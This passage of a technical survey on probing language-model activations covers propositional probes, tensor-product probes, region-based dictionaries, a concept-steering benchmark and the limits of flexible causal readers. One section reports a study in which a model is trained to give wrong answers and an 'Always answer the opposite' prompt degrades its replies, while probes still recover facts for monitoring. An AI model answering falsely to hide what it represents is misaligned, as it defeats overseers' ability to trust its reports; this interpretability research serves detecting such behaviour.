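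This problem doesn't show up in training accuracy, since all 148 ordinary probes classified their training images perfectly. Balancing each context for anything else that differs between the classes helps, as does testing the probes on examples that break the remaining correlations. Step 6 also helps, because changing something that only correlates with the feature shouldn't change what the network does with the feature.

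### Finding the concepts first and matching them afterwards

Once we know that a location varies, we need a way to follow it. Propositional probes do this for facts about entities, using the binding tags that link each entity to its attributes. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tested them on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, so there were six facts to recover.

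The method works as follows:

1. For each kind of word, a probe has one direction per possible value, such as one for each country. The direction is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values. At every token, the probe picks the value with the highest score, or "none" if all scores are below a threshold.
2. For each attribute it has found, the method measures how similar the binding tag at that token is to the tag at each name, and chooses the closest name.
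3. It outputs the pair as a fact. The kind of attribute determines the relation: a country means "lives in".

The similarity between the activations at tokens s and t is

d(hₛ, hₜ) = hₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ hₜ

where the columns of U are 50 directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and S gives more weight to the directions that matter most for binding. Every part of this reader is fixed, and only the outcome of the matching depends on the text.

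To find U, Feng and colleagues moved the tags of two names to their midpoint and did the same for two attributes, which removed the information about who had which attribute. They then calculated the second derivatives of the model's pairing with respect to small vectors added at the names and the attributes together. The matrix of these derivatives shows which directions affect binding, and U contains the strongest ones.

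They trained the probes only on template sentences, and tested them on the same kinds of facts in short stories and in Spanish translations of the stories. Exact match is the share of texts for which the method returned all six facts and nothing else. The overlap is the number of correct facts returned, divided by the number of different facts in the returned and true sets combined:

| | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
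|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, exact match | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Asking the model, exact match | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Probes, overlap | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model, overlap | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Probes, overlap after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Asking the model, overlap after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

On ordinary texts, asking the model works at least as well as probing it. Probes are useful when the model's answers are unreliable. Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then had no overlap with the facts, while the probes' output still had an overlap of 0.68. But the probes recovered all six facts in only 9% of the texts.

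Most errors on stories seem to come from recognising words rather than matching them. The four word probes found the right set of values in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the stories. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in 68% of stories, so matching would account for only the further drop to 55%.

The choice of subspace matters a lot. With 50 directions from distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace to swap, exact match on the templates fell to zero. The overlap fell to 0.35, close to the 0.33 that a method would score if it found every word but paired only half of them correctly. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the replacement also dropped the weights in S. Even with U, the similarity did not clearly separate the second person from the third in texts about three people, so the current method is probably too noisy for longer lists.

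Whole propositions are more informative to a monitor than a list of active concepts. But Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a monitor also needs to know whether the model holds a proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. Propositional probes recover the propositions a text states, but not which of these attitudes the model has toward them.

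### Building each direction from parts

The Othello network has a separate direction for "mine" on each square of the board. With 64 squares and three labels (mine, yours and empty), a set of ordinary linear probes has to learn 192 directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, from May 2026, builds all of them from one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label and a shared linear map M:

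B = M(h)

score for label c on square s = rₛᵀ B f_c

M turns the activation into a small matrix B, and the two vectors pick out one number from it. The score is still linear in h, so every pair of square and label has an ordinary direction.

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe was 99% accurate, like the ordinary probes, but had 58% as many parameters. Compressing the ordinary probes' weights to the same size with a standard low-rank approximation reduced their accuracy to 85%. This comparison favours the new probe, because it was trained to be accurate at that size, whereas the low-rank version only approximated weights that had already been trained. Using the new probe to change the label of one or more squares also produced almost exactly the right set of legal moves.

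The learned vectors reflect the layout of the board, although the probe received no information about which squares are adjacent. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space were also its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances explained 54% of the variance in similarity between squares, compared with 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards.

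These directions don't depend on context, but the formula also works if r depends on the context. Toy code C is the simplest case, with r = 1 when c = 0 and r = −1 when c = 1. Unlike a separate probe for each context, shared parts can predict directions for combinations missing from the training data. Leaving some combinations out of training would therefore be a good test of whether the parts are real. The researchers don't claim that the network computes tensor products, and their method requires knowing in advance which parts to look for.

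### One dictionary or many regions

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labeled data, but the method relies on each direction having a stable meaning. The weight on each dictionary direction changes with the input, but the direction and the label people give it stay fixed. For toy code A, the dictionary could have two entries for "v = +1", one for each slot. For code C, a single entry would respond to +1 in one context and −1 in the other, so neither label would fit.

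Lubana and colleagues objected in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also treat a token's features as independent of those at earlier tokens, even though language builds up over time. They proposed splitting each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new. This may help separate slowly changing context from what the current word adds, but it doesn't identify which directions change meaning.

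Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replace the single dictionary with many local ones. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, divides activation space into regions and describes an activation in region k as

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions that apply only there, and z says how far to move along each of them. Each activation has a probability of belonging to each region. They trained versions with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered a single word, such as "National", and others a whole theme, such as films.

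To test whether the regions have causal effects, they compared several ways of locating a variable for interchange interventions. Although their method learned its regions without labels, it beat a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks and was often competitive with distributed alignment search. Steering by moving an activation towards a region's centre usually worked about twice as well as steering with a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

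Regions suit a context-addressed code if different contexts fall in different parts of the space. If an activation in code C also records c, the four combinations of v and c form four clusters, each with a single value of v. But nothing in the model links the two clusters in which v is +1, so discovering that they mean the same thing still requires labeled examples from both contexts.

### A benchmark of concept recovery

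In September 2026, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten methods of recovering a concept that has many values, such as animals or countries. They drew random points from the shape that each method had found, moved the model's activation towards each point, and had another language model judge the output. A method scores well if the output is fluent, follows the original instruction, mentions the concept and covers many different examples of it. The table gives average scores from 0 to 2 for Gemma-3-1B on six concepts:

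| Shape of the concept | Score |
|---|---|
| Subspace centred on the concept's average activation (five methods) | 1.54–1.59 |
| One region from a mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 |
| Random points around the concept's average activation | 1.39 |
| One difference-of-means direction | 1.04 |
| Several directions from a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 |
| No steering, but a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.98 |

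Much of the subspaces' advantage comes from where they are centred. Subspaces that passed through the origin did worse in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the right centre did nearly as well as a fitted subspace, though they did much worse in the other three models. The average activation before an animal's name probably encodes that an animal comes next, and a subspace through the origin leaves that information out.

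The evidence for non-linear shapes is thin. Appapogu and colleagues fitted a curve through the average activations for the days of the week. The method doesn't apply to concepts without a natural order, such as animals. The curve did better than the best subspace in Gemma-3-27B (1.93 vs. 1.84), worse in Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 vs. 1.81) and about the same in Qwen-3.5-4B (1.73 vs. 1.72). Across all concepts, prompting was the best method in the larger models.

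The benchmark measures how well a method captures many values of one concept, not whether it can find a concept when its location changes. It also used only one region of the mixture for each concept, so it didn't test whether using several helps.

### Following a value to a different token

When the token position varies, a reader has to find the right token first. The simplest approach is a fixed rule. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used one for texts that begin by describing several beakers in order, with eight tokens for each. To read the state of beaker b, the probe averaged the activations at tokens 8b − 8 to 8b − 1. This rule works only if every text follows this template.

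An attention-weighted probe learns where to look:

score = a₁(w·h₁) + a₂(w·h₂) + … + b, with aⱼ = softmax over j of (q·hⱼ)

The vector q gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, and w reads the feature from them. Both vectors are the same for every text, but the weights aⱼ depend on the text. In a related result on images, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes generally matched the intended object better if they didn't depend on its position in the picture.

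A fixed q can select the right token only if something at that token marks it as relevant. In the story about Bob and Carla, the answer is at "coffee" or "beer" depending on the question, so no fixed q works for both questions. One could instead compute q from the activation at the final token, which holds the pointer. The probe would then have the same form as an attention head and might perform a retrieval that the model never does.

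### When the reader computes the answer itself

The main objection to flexible readers is that they may compute an answer the model never computed. An activation may contain everything needed to work out an answer without containing the answer. For example, a sufficiently powerful probe on the tokens of "7 + 6" could learn to add, so its success would not show that the model had added. The objection applies especially to readers that follow a moving location, because they must be more flexible than a fixed probe.

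Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect probes that memorise labels. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have represented them, so any success is due to the probe's ability to memorise. If a probe is 95% accurate on a real feature and 90% accurate on random labels, most of its accuracy could come from memorising. A probe that scores 93% and 55% is more informative, despite its slightly lower accuracy on the real feature.

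Requiring causal effects looks like a stronger safeguard. Distributed alignment search tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm that has an intermediate variable, such as "the first two inputs are equal":

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects the space.
2. Replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
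3. Reverse the rotation and run the rest of the network.
4. Train W, but not the network, so that the output matches what the algorithm would produce if its variable had the source's value.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that match on new inputs. Because W is linear, the method can find a variable only if it occupies a linear subspace.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without this restriction, when W may be any invertible function, one can align any algorithm that solves a task with any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every output. This works because no two inputs share an activation, so an unrestricted function can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return an activation that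 makes the network produce that output.

In experiments, such functions were also easy to learn. In one task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. A flexible non-linear map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. These models can't do the task at all, so the map must have supplied the solution. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

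### Limits on what a reader may do

One reply is to restrict the reader's capacity. A probe for code C needs only one extra choice, whether to multiply by +1 or −1, which leaves little room to compute anything else, but a network that produces a new direction for every input can compute almost anything. One control is to train the same reader with the selector's labels shuffled between inputs. If it does equally well, its accuracy comes from its flexibility and not from using the context. Another control is to train the reader on a network with random weights, although success there isn't always a sign of a problem, because even a random network preserves information about which words it received.

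The right capacity for a map is hard to justify in principle, because allowing only linear maps would also rule out non-linear codes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

Holding out whole contexts is a better test of whether a reader has found a rule than splitting the data at random. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the flexible map's accuracy was low, even though it generalised to new sentences with familiar names. A random split would have missed this failure. For a code like the spiral that stores the sounds of a word, one could fit the rotation on the early positions and test it on later ones. Separate probes for each context can't be tested this way, because they make no predictions for contexts they weren't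 trained on.

Causal tests remain necessary, but the theorem shows that they aren't sufficient when the intervention contains a powerful trained map. Swapping whole activations avoids this problem because there is nothing to train. Prakash and colleagues swapped whole activations, and Llama answered "beer", a word that didn't occur in the source story. No fitted map could have supplied that answer. But a whole activation carries much besides the pointer. Locating the pointer more precisely requires choosing a subspace, which must then also work on contexts that weren't used to choose it.
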